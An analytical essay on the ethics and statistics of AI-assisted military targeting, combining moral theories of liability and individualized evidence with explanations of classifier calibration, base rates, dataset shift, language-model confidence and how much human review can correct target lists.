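Lazar judges a killing by the probability the killer sincerely and sanely believes, even if a reasonable person would have believed something else, whereas Haque's minimum requires a reasonable belief. Suppose an officer overrides a low score because of a sincere but foolish hunch. On Lazar's argument, that killing would be less disrespectful than one by an officer who knew the odds, while Haque would prohibit it outright. Neither view helps a commander who suspects that the software is often wrong and avoids finding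 out, because Lazar does not count self-deception as sincere belief.

### Liability and the attacker's evidence

These theories all start from the attacker's uncertainty, but Jeff McMahan, whose work has shaped much of the recent debate on killing in war, starts from the person under attack. Someone is *liable* to be killed if, because of how he has acted, killing him would not wrong him or violate his rights. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan (2005) argues that a person becomes liable by being morally responsible, through action that lacks objective justification, for a threat of unjust harm.

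A person can be liable to be killed without being to blame. A careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control is liable if killing him is the only way to save a pedestrian, because he chose to do something that he knew carried a small risk to others. But a man whose phone a villain has secretly wired to a bomb is not liable, even though pressing "send" will kill someone, because he could not have foreseen it. A shopkeeper who sells batteries to a bomb maker without any reason for suspicion seems to be in a similar position. His batteries may contribute to an attack, and the software may be right about every one of his contacts, but he is still not liable.

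On this view, liability can come in degrees, but the degree depends on a man's responsibility for the threat and not on how much the attacker knows, so an accurate score of 0.95 does not make him 95 percent liable. McMahan (2011), in *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War*, insists that liability depends on what a person does, not on membership in a group, and compares liability by membership to the reasoning of terrorists. The law, by contrast, lets a force decide that all active members of an armed group are targets.

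In McMahan's theory, liability also depends on whether the war is just. Soldiers who fight with justification for a just cause do not become liable by fighting, although the law lets the enemy shoot them. Even an attacker on the just side can be unsure both whether a man is an enemy fighter and whether that fighter is liable. If there is a 95 percent chance that he is an enemy fighter, and 95 percent of such fighters are liable, the chance that he is a liable fighter is only about 90 percent.

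Lazar objects that McMahan's criterion cannot correctly separate people who may be attacked from people who may not. Many soldiers on the unjust side pose little threat or have good excuses, while many civilians bear some small responsibility for the war. If a little responsibility is enough, the theory permits attacks on far too many civilians. If a lot is required, it permits attacks on too few soldiers for anyone to fight a war. McMahan replies that soldiers who go armed into a war zone are prepared to kill and so put others at serious risk, whereas one civilian's vote or taxes make almost no difference. Whether or not his reply succeeds, his theory does not support a program that treats any connection to an armed group as a sign of guilt.

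### Reasonable mistakes

If liability depends on the facts, a strike on a harmless man wrongs him however good the evidence was. McMahan's *Basis of Moral Liability* includes a case of mistaken identity that resembles a face recognition error. A murderer has escaped from prison, and his identical twin, whose car has broken down nearby, knocks at a house to ask to use the phone. The frightened resident mistakes him for the murderer and lunges at him with a knife. Most people think the twin may kill the resident if that is the only way to survive, even if the resident is acting reasonably.

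A natural view is that the resident is excused but not justified. A justified act is right in the circumstances, while an excused act is wrong but the person is not to blame for it. McMahan gives a reason to think that mistakes of fact can only excuse. If a man points a gun at you and you know it is empty, killing him is clearly unjustified, and it is hard to see how not knowing could make it justified.

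But people must be able to follow a rule before they know the facts. In an earlier theory of self-defense, Ferzan proposed that a defender is justified only if the apparent attacker really is culpable, even if the defender misjudges how much force he needs. McMahan (2005), in *Self-Defense and Culpability*, responds with two versions of a case. In one, a woman forces a man into a game of Russian roulette. In the other, a villain has convinced her that she is helping with a psychology experiment and that her gun holds only a blank. The man sees the same thing in both versions, so the law cannot permit him to shoot in only one of them.

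Both ideas can be right if they answer different questions. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, McMahan distinguishes what is permissible relative to the evidence from what is permissible relative to the facts. A rule for human reviewers has to be based on the evidence, because they cannot act on facts they do not have. A reviewer who followed the rule carefully may deserve no blame, but the force may still owe the victim's family something. Linda Eggert's *Autonomised harming* (2023) rejects the idea that innocent people harmed by a machine's own decision have merely suffered bad luck, like someone struck by lightning. There is even less reason to call it luck with decision support, where a responsible human chooses to strike. This does not settle whether the reviewer also has dirty hands.

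### Whether a profile can be enough

In a signature strike, the attacker selects targets by a pattern of behavior without knowing who they are. Global-e's *What's Wrong with "Signature Strikes"?* expresses doubt that an attacker who has only profiled people by sensors, video and intelligence has done everything feasible to verify them. There is also a moral objection that would apply even if the profile were very accurate.

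Its best-known version is a hypothetical traffic accident in Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence*. A taxi weaving across the road at night forces Mrs. Smith to swerve into a parked car, and she breaks both legs. The town has two taxi companies, Red Cab and Green Cab, and Red Cab owns, say, 60 percent of the taxis. A civil court only needs to find that Red Cab was more likely than not responsible, and 60 percent meets that standard. Yet it seems unjust to make the company pay on this evidence alone.

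Thomson's explanation is that the evidence has no suitable causal connection to the accident. If a witness says the taxi looked red, and it was red, then its color helped cause the testimony. But Red Cab's market share would have been the same whichever taxi was on the road that night. The underlying idea, as summarized in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that a correct verdict should not be correct just by luck.

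Suppose software flags the man in the city because he often changes his phone, has moved house several times and is in a chat group with a known militant. Suppose also that 95 percent of people who fit this description belong to the armed group. If the force kills him for that reason alone, Thomson's argument suggests that it has treated him as the town would treat Red Cab. The 95 percent figure is a fact about other people, and it would be the same if he were one of the 5 percent who do not belong.

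The analogy is imperfect because some of his habits, such as changing phones, may result from being a militant. Such a habit would be connected to that fact in much the way the witness's testimony is. His age, sex and the district he lives in are more like the market share. A single score combines both kinds of evidence, so a reviewer who sees only the score cannot tell how much of it comes from each.

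Critics of Thomson can point out that individualized evidence may be weak. If a profile is right 95 percent of the time and eyewitnesses only 80 percent, a force that relies on witnesses will kill the wrong person in 20 of every 100 strikes rather than five. It would be little consolation to the extra 15 victims that the evidence was about them personally. Sparing a militant may also allow further deaths, whereas rejecting Mrs. Smith's claim leaves her with a loss she has already suffered.

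These are good reasons not to replace strong statistics with weak testimony, but they do not count against requiring both, which would spare more civilians and let more fighters go. The harder challenge is that soldiers already rely on statistics whenever they shoot someone because of his uniform. McMahan thinks that if about 95 percent of enemy soldiers on the unjust side are liable, it may be permissible, relative to the evidence, to shoot one about whom the attacker knows nothing else.

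But a soldier in uniform has chosen to look like a threat. McMahan compares a harmless soldier to a practical joker who pretends to be about to commit murder. If the victim shoots him in apparent self-defense, the joker bears most of the responsibility. The man who changes phones has done nothing comparable. Refugees move house often, and a person can hardly avoid every habit that might resemble a militant's, particularly when the list of habits is secret. A profile based on openly hostile conduct, such as setting up a mortar, can therefore justify an attack in a way that a profile of ordinary habits cannot. At least when there is time to look further, an attacker who has only such habits as evidence should investigate before deciding whether to strike.

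More surveillance helps only if it would produce different evidence when the target is civilian. In September 2015, coalition aircraft bombed the homes of the Razzo family in Mosul, killing four people, because analysts thought the Islamic State was using the buildings. The analysts had 95 minutes of drone footage, which showed unarmed men opening a gate for cars. In its report, the coalition interpreted this as "access control." Haque objects in Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities* that evidence equally consistent with military and civilian use brings the attacker no closer to verifying the target. If men open gates just as often at family homes as at headquarters, seeing them do it does not change *p*. A reviewer who watches more of this footage may still become more confident, even though the strike is no more justified.

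### A thousand strikes

Suppose a force attacks only when the probability of a correct identification is 0.95, that this figure is accurate, and that each strike kills one person. A thousand strikes on separate individuals would be expected to kill 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 misidentified people. After fourteen strikes, it is more likely than not that at least one victim was misidentified. At the average pace of the campaign against Iran, a force would reach a thousand strikes in about three days, though many of the targets there were installations rather than individuals.

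If the mistakes are independent of one another, the total would usually be between about 36 and 64. If many of the identifications rest on the same faulty database, the force could make hardly any mistakes or several hundred, although the expected number would still be 50.

On the weighing view, the number of strikes makes no difference in itself. If *W* is nine times *B*, each strike at 0.95 has an expected gain of 0.95*B* and an expected cost of 0.45*B*. A thousand strikes have the same ratio, with a gain of 950*B* and a cost of 450*B*. A fixed threshold handles multiple strikes less well. Under a rule that requires 0.95, two independent strikes may each pass, but the chance that both are correct is only about 0.90, so it is unclear whether the rule permits a single order covering both. Philosophers call this the agglomeration problem, and it is one reason to doubt that a single number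 can mark the limit of what is permissible.

McMahan's 2011 article discusses a similar case, in which a helicopter crew on the just side sees 100 people in enemy uniform and knows that one is a civilian whom the enemy forced to wear it. The crew shoots them all, one by one. McMahan argues that this need not violate the ban on intentionally killing the innocent, because the crew makes a reasonable mistake about who the civilian is. The civilian's death then counts as a side effect, which the good done by the attack may outweigh. By the same reasoning, the 50 people in the example would be collateral damage.

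McMahan adds that the same could be true if 99 of the 100 were civilians. This is hard to reconcile with his explanation, since the crew could not then reasonably believe that any particular one was a combatant. Haque's minimum would prohibit all of those shots. It would not by itself rule out a thousand strikes at 0.95. His stricter standard for people who pose no immediate threat probably would, unless 0.95 amounts to conclusive reason.

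The number of strikes can also matter because strikes are not equally valuable. A force usually attacks the most important people first and works down the list. If *W* is nine times *B* for the first names, the minimum certainty is 0.9. If a successful strike further down achieves only a quarter as much, *W* is 36 times *B* and the minimum rises to about 0.97. A threshold of 0.95 would then be strict enough at the top of the list but too low further down. This is more likely to happen when software makes it easy to add names.

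The harm is also easier to see across the whole program than in a single file. A reviewer with one file can truthfully say that the man is probably a fighter, but a commander who approves a thousand strikes at an accuracy of 0.95 knows that about 50 people will die by mistake, even if nobody can identify them. Raising the accuracy to 0.98 would spare about 30 of them. In any one file, the improvement is only three percentage points, which a busy reviewer might reasonably think too small to wait for.

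## How classifiers report uncertainty

The estimate of 50 mistaken killings in a thousand strikes depends on 0.95 being an accurate probability. Software can display 0.95 beside a name when the real chance is far lower, so a reviewer needs to know where the number comes from and when to rely on it.

### From an image or record to a score

A classifier works with numbers called features. In a personal record, these might include how many phones a man used last year, how often he moved house, and whether he shares a chat group with a known militant. An image starts as the brightness and color of each pixel. A neural network computes features from these in layers, typically edges first and then more complex shapes such as wheels. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's weights until its outputs match the labels people gave to a large set of examples as closely as possible.

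The simplest classifier for records multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a starting value. The total, *z*, is the raw output, or logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The logistic function turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

Here exp(*x*) is *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Suppose the starting value is −4, and the software adds 1.5 for frequent changes of phone, 1.5 for frequent moves and 3 for the chat group. A man with all three traits has a *z* of 2 and a score of 0.88. Without the chat group, his *z* is −1 and his score is 0.27.

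If there are more than two possible answers, the network computes one raw output for each class, and the softmax function converts them into scores that add up to 1:

score of class *k* = exp(*z* of class *k*) / sum of exp(*z*) over all classes

Suppose an image of a vehicle produces raw outputs of 4 for missile launcher, 2 for truck and 1 for bus. Softmax converts these to scores of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The three scores still add up to 1 if the vehicle is a drilling rig and the list has no such class. Softmax also depends only on the differences between raw outputs, so outputs of −2, −4 and −5 would give the same scores, even if such low values mean that the image hardly resembles any of the three classes.

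The system then makes a proposal if the score reaches a set threshold. Face recognition software, for example, reduces a face to a "faceprint" and compares it with those in a database, as Rosenzweig and Pacholska (2025) explain in *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law*. The success rate can exceed 99 percent with photos taken for the purpose, but the error rate can reach 20 percent or more with poorer photos, such as those taken in motion. Here too, a higher threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones, and Rosenzweig and Pacholska know of no public information on the thresholds that armed forces require.

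A match score usually measures how alike two faceprints are. It can be read as a probability only if somebody has checked how often matches with that score are correct. The same applies to the rating from 1 to 100 that Lavender reportedly gave residents of Gaza.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For every value of *p*, this means that

probability(prediction is correct, given a score of *p*) = *p*

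Of 100 vehicles that it labels as launchers with a score of 0.8, about 80 should be launchers. To test this, engineers need cases whose true class they know. They sort the cases into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct predictions. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |share correct − average score|

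Suppose a classifier gives 600 of 1,000 vehicles an average score of 0.95 but classifies only 85 percent of them correctly. It gives the other 400 an average score of 0.70 and classifies 65 percent of them correctly. The calibration error, weighted by group size, is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08.

Many neural networks are overconfident, meaning that their scores are higher than their accuracy. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a small network of a 1998 design with a much deeper one. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average score was well above its accuracy, while the smaller network's scores roughly matched its accuracy. They suggest that large networks soon classify nearly all their training examples correctly, after which training can still reduce the measured error by pushing the scores closer to 1. This raises the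 scores more than it raises accuracy on new images.

Temperature scaling is a simple correction that divides every raw output by the same number *T* before applying softmax. Engineers choose *T* using labeled examples kept out of training. With a *T* of 2, the raw outputs for the vehicle become 2, 1 and 0.5, and its scores become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The correction changes the stated confidence but not the order of the scores, so the launcher still comes first and the prediction stays the same. For one deep network tested on small photos in 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.53 percent to 1.26 percent. But if two vehicles labeled as launchers have the same set of scores, a reviewer still can't use those scores to tell which one is really a truck.

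A calibrated classifier can also be useless. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that software can achieve calibration by giving every case the same score, equal to the overall frequency. If 1 percent of a population belongs to an armed group, a score of 0.01 for everyone is perfectly calibrated but does not help identify the group's members. Scores that are calibrated overall can also be wrong for a particular district. Suppose half of all scores of 0.9 come from a district where the software is right 99 percent of the time, and half from a district where it is right 81 percent of the time. A reviewer who handles only the second district will see nearly twice as many errors as the score implies.

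### Rare targets and false alarms

A classifier that rarely makes mistakes can still produce a list that is mostly wrong if there are few targets. Suppose a city has a million adults, of whom 10,000 belong to an armed group and the rest are civilians. The classifier flags 90 percent of the members and 1 percent of the civilians.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
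| **Civilians** | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| **Total** | 18,900 | 981,100 | 1,000,000 |

About 48 percent of the people on the list are members. The *false positive rate* is the share of all civilians whom the software flags (9,900 out of 990,000, or 1 percent). The *false discovery rate* is the share of flagged people who are civilians (9,900 out of 18,900, or about 52 percent). A reviewer with a name from the list needs the false discovery rate, though a developer could truthfully advertise the much lower false positive rate.

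The two rates are connected through the base rate, the share of members in the population. If *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of members the software finds and *f* the false positive rate, then

false discovery rate = *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *tb*]

With the same software, the false discovery rate falls to about 4 percent in a district where one adult in five is a member, and rises to about 92 percent where only one in a thousand is. A force that extends its search from a militant stronghold to a whole country can therefore turn a fairly accurate list into a very inaccurate one. For a false discovery rate of 5 percent in the city of a million, the software would have to wrongly flag no more than about one civilian in 2,100 while still finding 90 percent of members.

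Writers on targeting often use one term for both the false positive rate and the false discovery rate. Wolf defines the "rate of false positives" as the rate at which non-targets are wrongly classified as targets. But he also uses the term for a false discovery rate, in an example where 99 percent of the people who match a profile completely are fighters and the remaining 1 in 100 are not. If the software correctly identifies 9,000 members in a population that includes 990,000 civilians, a false discovery rate of 1 percent means about 91 civilians on the list, while a false positive rate of 1 percent means 9,900.

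A classifier's false positive rate can be much lower than its false discovery rate, as in a face recognition test by the American Civil Liberties Union that Rosenzweig and Pacholska describe. Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 of 533 members of the US Congress with police photos of people who had been arrested, a false positive rate of about 5 percent. But if none of the members was in the police database, every match was wrong, so the false discovery rate was 100 percent. Amazon replied that the testers had used a threshold of 80 percent instead of the 95 percent it recommended for law enforcement.

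A score calibrated on the population the force is searching already accounts for the base rate. If such a score is 0.9, nine in ten people with that score are members, and a reviewer who lowered it because members are rare would be counting the base rate twice. But calibration error can be low for the whole city and high among the people flagged. Suppose the 18,900 flagged people have an average score of 0.9 but only 48 percent are members, and everyone else's scores are accurate. Because the flagged people are under 2 percent of the population, the citywide calibration error is only about 0.008. Developers therefore need to test calibration separately among people above the threshold.

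### When the battlefield differs from the training data

Temperature scaling and similar corrections work when new cases resemble the cases engineers used to tune them. Guo and colleagues state this assumption, and *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) notes that for a long time most of the field tested new methods only under that condition.

A change in the base rate is enough to make a classifier's probability scores wrong. Developers often train on a collection with far more targets than the real population, so that the software has enough examples to learn from. Suppose half of the training records belong to members of a clandestine group, and a score of 0.9 is correct for that collection. That score is then nine times as common among members as among civilians. In a city where civilians outnumber members 99 to 1, the odds that a person with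 this score is a member are only 9 to 99, a probability of about 8 percent. Engineers can correct for this if they know the real base rate, but nobody knows it for a clandestine group.

What the evidence indicates can also change. Once bombing drives families from their homes, frequent changes of address are no longer a sign of a militant in hiding. Fighters who learn that the software tracks their phones may stop switching phones. Images may differ from the training examples in sensor, season, smoke or viewing angle.

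In a 2021 US Air Force test, experimental target recognition software greatly overestimated its own accuracy. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reports that developers had trained the software to find a single missile from an oblique angle, but the test required it to find several from almost directly above. It was right about 25 percent of the time, while its own confidence was 90 percent. "It was confidently wrong," Major General Daniel Simpson said, according to Air Force Times. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes the change that caused the drop in accuracy as a subtle tweak.

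Lehmann and colleagues measured the same effect more systematically. They tested 16 image models on four collections of satellite and aerial images, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels. With clear images, average accuracy was 84 percent and the scores were close to accurate. Accuracy fell to 34 percent at the third level of cloud and 15 percent at the fifth, where cloud covered the whole image and no model could be expected to see through it. Useful scores would have fallen with the accuracy, but almost every model became overconfident. At the third level, models trained on satellite or aerial images had an average calibration error of 0.40, against 0.24 for general-purpose models. Temperature scaling tuned on clear images left the error of the satellite and aerial models at 0.40.

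Newer image models may handle changes in the data better. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that their calibration stayed fairly stable under both artificial corruption and real changes in the data. One family, ConvNeXt, remained underconfident, with confidence scores lower than its accuracy. This is good evidence that overconfidence is not inevitable, but it comes mainly from everyday photographs. In the tests on overhead images, the models trained on such images were more overconfident than the others, although differences in size, design and training methods may explain this. A force therefore can't infer calibration from a model's age or specialization. Developers also seldom publish the relevant tests. Lehmann and colleagues examined 152 papers on models for satellite and aerial data, and none reported a measure of calibration.

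### Noisy evidence and unfamiliar cases

A score of 0.55 can have two different causes. The image may be so blurred that launchers and trucks look alike, which statisticians call *aleatoric* uncertainty, or it may clearly show a vehicle unlike anything in the training data, which they call *epistemic* uncertainty. A sharper image can resolve the first kind but does little for the second, which calls for more training examples or a person who recognizes the vehicle. A single score does not distinguish the two, and an unfamiliar vehicle can score 0.95 as easily as 0.55.

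One way to look for unfamiliar cases is to train several classifiers, called an *ensemble*, from different random starting points and compare their answers. If five of them score a vehicle at 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.64, and the wide spread suggests that the training data did not settle how to classify it. The classifiers can also agree and be wrong, because all five learned from the same data and may share its errors. In the cloud tests, ensembles of five reduced overconfidence somewhat at the third level but still left large errors, and for one model they made calibration worse at the fifth. The five members shared most of their network, which probably limited how much they could disagree.

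Lehmann and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits many functions to the data instead of just one. It roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, but tripled the calibration error on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers. Suppose engineers have 999 labeled images and want the set to include the right answer at least 90 percent of the time. They look up the score the classifier gave each image's correct class and find the cutoff that 900 of these scores reach. If the cutoff is 0.2, the set for a new image contains every class that scores at least 0.2. For the vehicle with scores of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, the set is "launcher or truck," so the reviewer can see that the software has not ruled out a truck.

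Conformal prediction's mathematical guarantee holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, but it is an average over all cases and requires new cases to come from the same source as the 999. In the city of a million, software that answered "civilian" for everyone would include the right answer 99 percent of the time. Some versions guarantee a rate for each class separately, so that, for example, the set leaves out "civilian" for at most 1 percent of civilians. This limits the false positive rate, but when targets are rare, the false discovery rate can still be over half.

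*Out-of-distribution detection* is meant to identify inputs that differ from the training data. Many detectors use the network's internal features instead of its final score. They measure how far a new image is from the average of each known class, or from the most similar training images, and raise a flag if the distance is too large. One such detector, TARDIS, was designed for satellite images, and its developers tested it on 17 kinds of change. These methods are not guaranteed to catch every unfamiliar input, and somebody has to choose the distance that triggers the flag. They also miss inputs that only look familiar, such as a good decoy.

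A rule that reserves careful human review for low-scoring predictions will fail in the conditions where the software is least reliable. With clear images, discarding the 10 percent of predictions with the lowest scores made the remaining ones more accurate. Under heavy cloud, doing so barely improved accuracy, because many of the wrong predictions had high scores.

### Errors that no score reveals

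The data that engineers use to check the scores cont
ain some errors. Suppose one in ten people whom analysts labeled as members were really civilians, with these errors spread evenly across the scores. A score of 0.95 could match the labels perfectly, yet only about 86 percent of the people with that score would be members. The models in an ensemble trained on the same labels would agree on the wrong answer, and conformal prediction would treat that answer as correct.

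Biased training data can do similar damage. In an example from Wolf, most of the targets in the training data belong to one ethnic group and most of the civilians to another. The software may then treat ethnicity as a sign of being a target. If the force uses the software in a town where the civilians belong to the first group, the software is likely to flag many of them as targets, with scores based on a pattern that doesn't apply there.

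Records can also be out of date. A photograph shows one moment, as Voss (2025) points out in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, and an overhead image cannot show what is inside a building. A classifier may be right that a photograph shows a military compound, but its score does not fall as the photograph ages. The strike on the school in Minab, which Klare reports killed more than 170 people, mostly students, shows the harm an old record can lead to, whatever part software played. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. Some targeting experts now hope that software could automatically compare records with public maps and flag conflicts for a person to check.

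Finally, the score may give the probability that someone belongs to an armed group, when the legal question is whether he is a lawful target. Proxy features such as phone habits can at best show whether he resembles people whom analysts labeled as members. Voss notes that states and lawyers disagree about which members of an armed group an attacker may target. If only 80 percent of the members in a database are lawful targets under the rule a force has adopted, a perfectly calibrated 0.95 for membership means a probability of about 0.76 that the person is a lawful target. Better calibration cannot close this gap, because the label is defined by membership.

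### Confidence stated by language models

Targeting software increasingly includes large language models, which produce text one piece at a time. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical division of labor in which image models find vehicles and weapons in sensor feeds, while language models write briefings and draft reports. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterward. One of those models was Anthropic's Claude. Fortune (2026) reported in March that OpenAI and xAI quickly reached deals with the Pentagon after its partnership with Anthropic broke down over permitted uses of Claude.

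A user can ask a language model how sure it is, and it may reply "90 percent." The model generates this number the same way it generates the rest of its answer, not from a softmax over "target" and "civilian." *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns from its training text how people express confidence, not how often they turn out to be right.

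Some models report their uncertainty quite well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability for each answer. The models were graded by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and always says "25 percent" can expect 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five models scored worse than that guesser would. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested, but the range of scores shows that a military force would have to test the particular model it uses.

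A more recent model overestimated its chances on a much harder task. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematics problems that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of solving. Its estimates for the 87 valid problems averaged 61.7 percent, but it solved only nine (10.3 percent). The estimates still helped to rank the problems, as the model solved 4 of the 17 it had rated at 75 percent or more and 5 of the other 70.

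Proving theorems is very different from identifying vehicles, and choosing only problems with high estimates tends to select those that the model overrated. But a target list is selected in the same way, since it contains only the highest-scoring cases. If a language model's confidence in targets behaved like this, it could help a force decide which files to examine first, but it could not show that any target met a standard such as reasonable certainty.

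A model's internal activity may predict its errors better than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that estimates accuracy from this activity and steers the stated confidence to match, which substantially reduced calibration error. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in two small models that answer questions about degraded images. Reading internal activity requires access that companies often do not give their customers.

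Language models can also omit uncertainty that other software has reported. If an image classifier gives a vehicle a score of 0.62 as a launcher and a language model summarizes this as "a probable launcher," the reader of the briefing doesn't see the score or the 38 percent chance that the vehicle is something else.

### How intelligence analysts express confidence

Human analysts have the same difficulty with words, and US intelligence agencies have written rules to address it. Their analytic standards, as Voss describes them, separate the *degree of likelihood* of an event from the analyst's *level of confidence* in the judgment. Two analysts might both put the chance that a launcher is in a certain hangar tonight at 70 percent. One has low confidence because the estimate rests on a single informant, while the other has high confidence because months of surveillance show the launcher there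 seven nights in ten. One more report could easily change the first estimate but would hardly affect the second. A classifier's score gives only the likelihood, so it would not distinguish between these two cases.

"Likely" and "probable" can mean a chance as low as 55 percent, and "unlikely" can mean one as high as 45 percent. A commander who hears that a building is "likely" a headquarters may not realize that there could be a 45 percent chance it is something else. Voss adds that analysts sometimes confuse likelihood with confidence, and that operations and intelligence staff use different standards for words about certainty. The Pentagon acknowledged the problem in 2022 and planned to standardize the terms. It is unclear whether the Pentagon did so before Hegseth cut the program that included the plan.

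Analysts also tend to simplify uncertain evidence. Voss describes a "best guess" habit of either accepting such evidence fully or rejecting it. If an identification depends on three independent facts, each 80 percent likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is about 51 percent. An analyst who accepts each fact in turn may report the identification as nearly certain. A classifier that combines the three probabilities correctly would avoid this mistake.

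An analyst's report should contain more than a probability, because the US standards require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternative explanations. Analysts do not always comply, and in a law for the 2023 fiscal year Congress ordered five years of annual training in the standards. When analysts do comply, a reviewer can see that a judgment rests on one old photograph and ask for a new one. A reviewer given only a score of 0.95 would first have to find out that the photograph was old.

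## When an override makes the decision better

A reviewer who discovers that a recommendation depends on an old photograph knows something the score does not reflect, and can improve the decision by holding fire for that reason. An override is useful only if the reviewer has relevant information that the system lacks, or good reason to think the system is operating outside the conditions in which it works. Otherwise, the reviewer is replacing the system's estimate with one that is probably worse.

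### Broken legs and hunches

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a justified override in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula uses a professor's age, field and personality to estimate a 90 percent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. It makes sense to override the formula, because the injury will almost certainly keep him at home and is so rare that the formula doesn't include it. But Meehl also found that formulas generally predicted at least as well as clinicians. He and two colleagues later concluded that clinicians who are allowed to override a formula find too many exceptions.

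The more strongly a new fact favors one answer, the more it should change the estimate. Suppose a calibrated score gives a truck a 90 percent chance of being a missile launcher, or odds of 9 to 1. A patrol then reports that workers are unloading water pipes from it. If such a report is 30 times as likely for an ordinary truck as for a launcher, the odds fall to 9 to 30, a probability of about 23 percent.

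A reviewer's hunch rarely deserves this much weight if it comes from the same data as the score. A reviewer may read that a man changes his phone every few months and feel surer that he is a militant, but the score already includes his phone habits, so the reviewer is counting them twice. A new observation should raise a calibrated score only if, among people with the same score, it is more common in members of the armed group than in civilians.

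An override can sometimes improve a decision even when the reviewer and the software see the same picture, because software can weigh its data badly and people can bring outside knowledge. Someone who grew up near an oil field may recognize a drilling rig that the software has scored as a launcher. But the reviewer needs to know which data the system used. If the screen shows only a name and a score, a reviewer who learns that the named man's brother is a militant can't tell whether the score already includes this.

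If a force starts using the software in a region where nobody has tested it, the reviewer has reason to give its score little weight, but no new evidence that the target is a civilian. The decision then depends on the other evidence, and there may be hardly any. Doubts about the software are therefore often enough to justify an override to refrain, but an officer who distrusts a low score still needs separate evidence that the target is lawful before overriding it to strike.

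### How much reviewers can improve a list

Suppose reviewers check the list from the city of a million, which has 9,000 members and 9,900 civilians. They reject 60 percent of the civilians and, by mistake, 10 percent of the members. That leaves 8,100 members and 3,960 civilians, so the share of names that are correct rises from about 48 percent to about 67 percent.

The general rule is

odds after review = odds before review × (share of members kept / share of civilians kept)

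Here the last term is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, which raises the odds from 0.91 to 2.05. For the list to be 90 percent correct, it could include only 900 civilians alongside the 8,100 members, so the reviewers would have to reject about 91 percent of the civilians without rejecting any more members. The formula *W*/(*W* + *B*) also gives 90 percent as the minimum certainty if a mistaken killing is nine times as bad as a successful strike is good.

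A high rejection rate does not prove that the review is careful. These reviewers rejected 6,840 names, or 36 percent of the list. Rejecting the same number at random would have shortened the list but left it only 48 percent correct.

Adding reviewers could help a great deal if their mistakes were independent. If three reviewers checked each name in turn, with the same error rates as before, about 6,560 members and 630 civilians would remain on the list, and it would be 91 percent correct. But reviewers who all read the same file are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

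Suppose half of the civilians are on the list because phone records link them to the wrong numbers. Reviewers who consult the same records will usually find what looks like confirmation. If they reject only 20 percent of these 4,950 people, 3,960 will remain. The list would then be 67 percent correct even if the reviewers caught every other civilian on it, and 58 percent correct if they caught only 60 percent of the others. A patrol or a new image would help more than another person reading the file, because neither depends on the phone records.

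### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Reviewers could also achieve more by concentrating on the names most likely to be wrong. Engineers have devised rules for when software should withhold its answer and pass a case to a person. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) trace the idea to 1970 and explain that software may withhold an answer because a case is ambiguous or too unlike the training data.

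C. K. Chow's classic rule for ambiguous cases assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and a penalty of *c* to referring the case to a person. If the more likely answer has probability *p*, giving it has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, so the software should refer the case when 1 − *p* is greater than *c*. If the only classes are target and non-target and *c* is 0.2, the software refers cases in which the probability of a target is between 0.2 and 0.8. On either side of that range, the exact probability doesn't affect the answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96, which lead to the same answer.

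In targeting, the two mistakes aren't equally harmful, which shifts the range for referral. Suppose the penalty is 9 for proposing a civilian, 1 for leaving out a member, and 0.45 for a referral. If *p* is the probability that someone is a member, proposing him has an expected penalty of 9 × (1 − *p*), and leaving him out has an expected penalty of *p*. The software should then refer every case where *p* is between 0.45 and 0.95, including many that look fairly certain.

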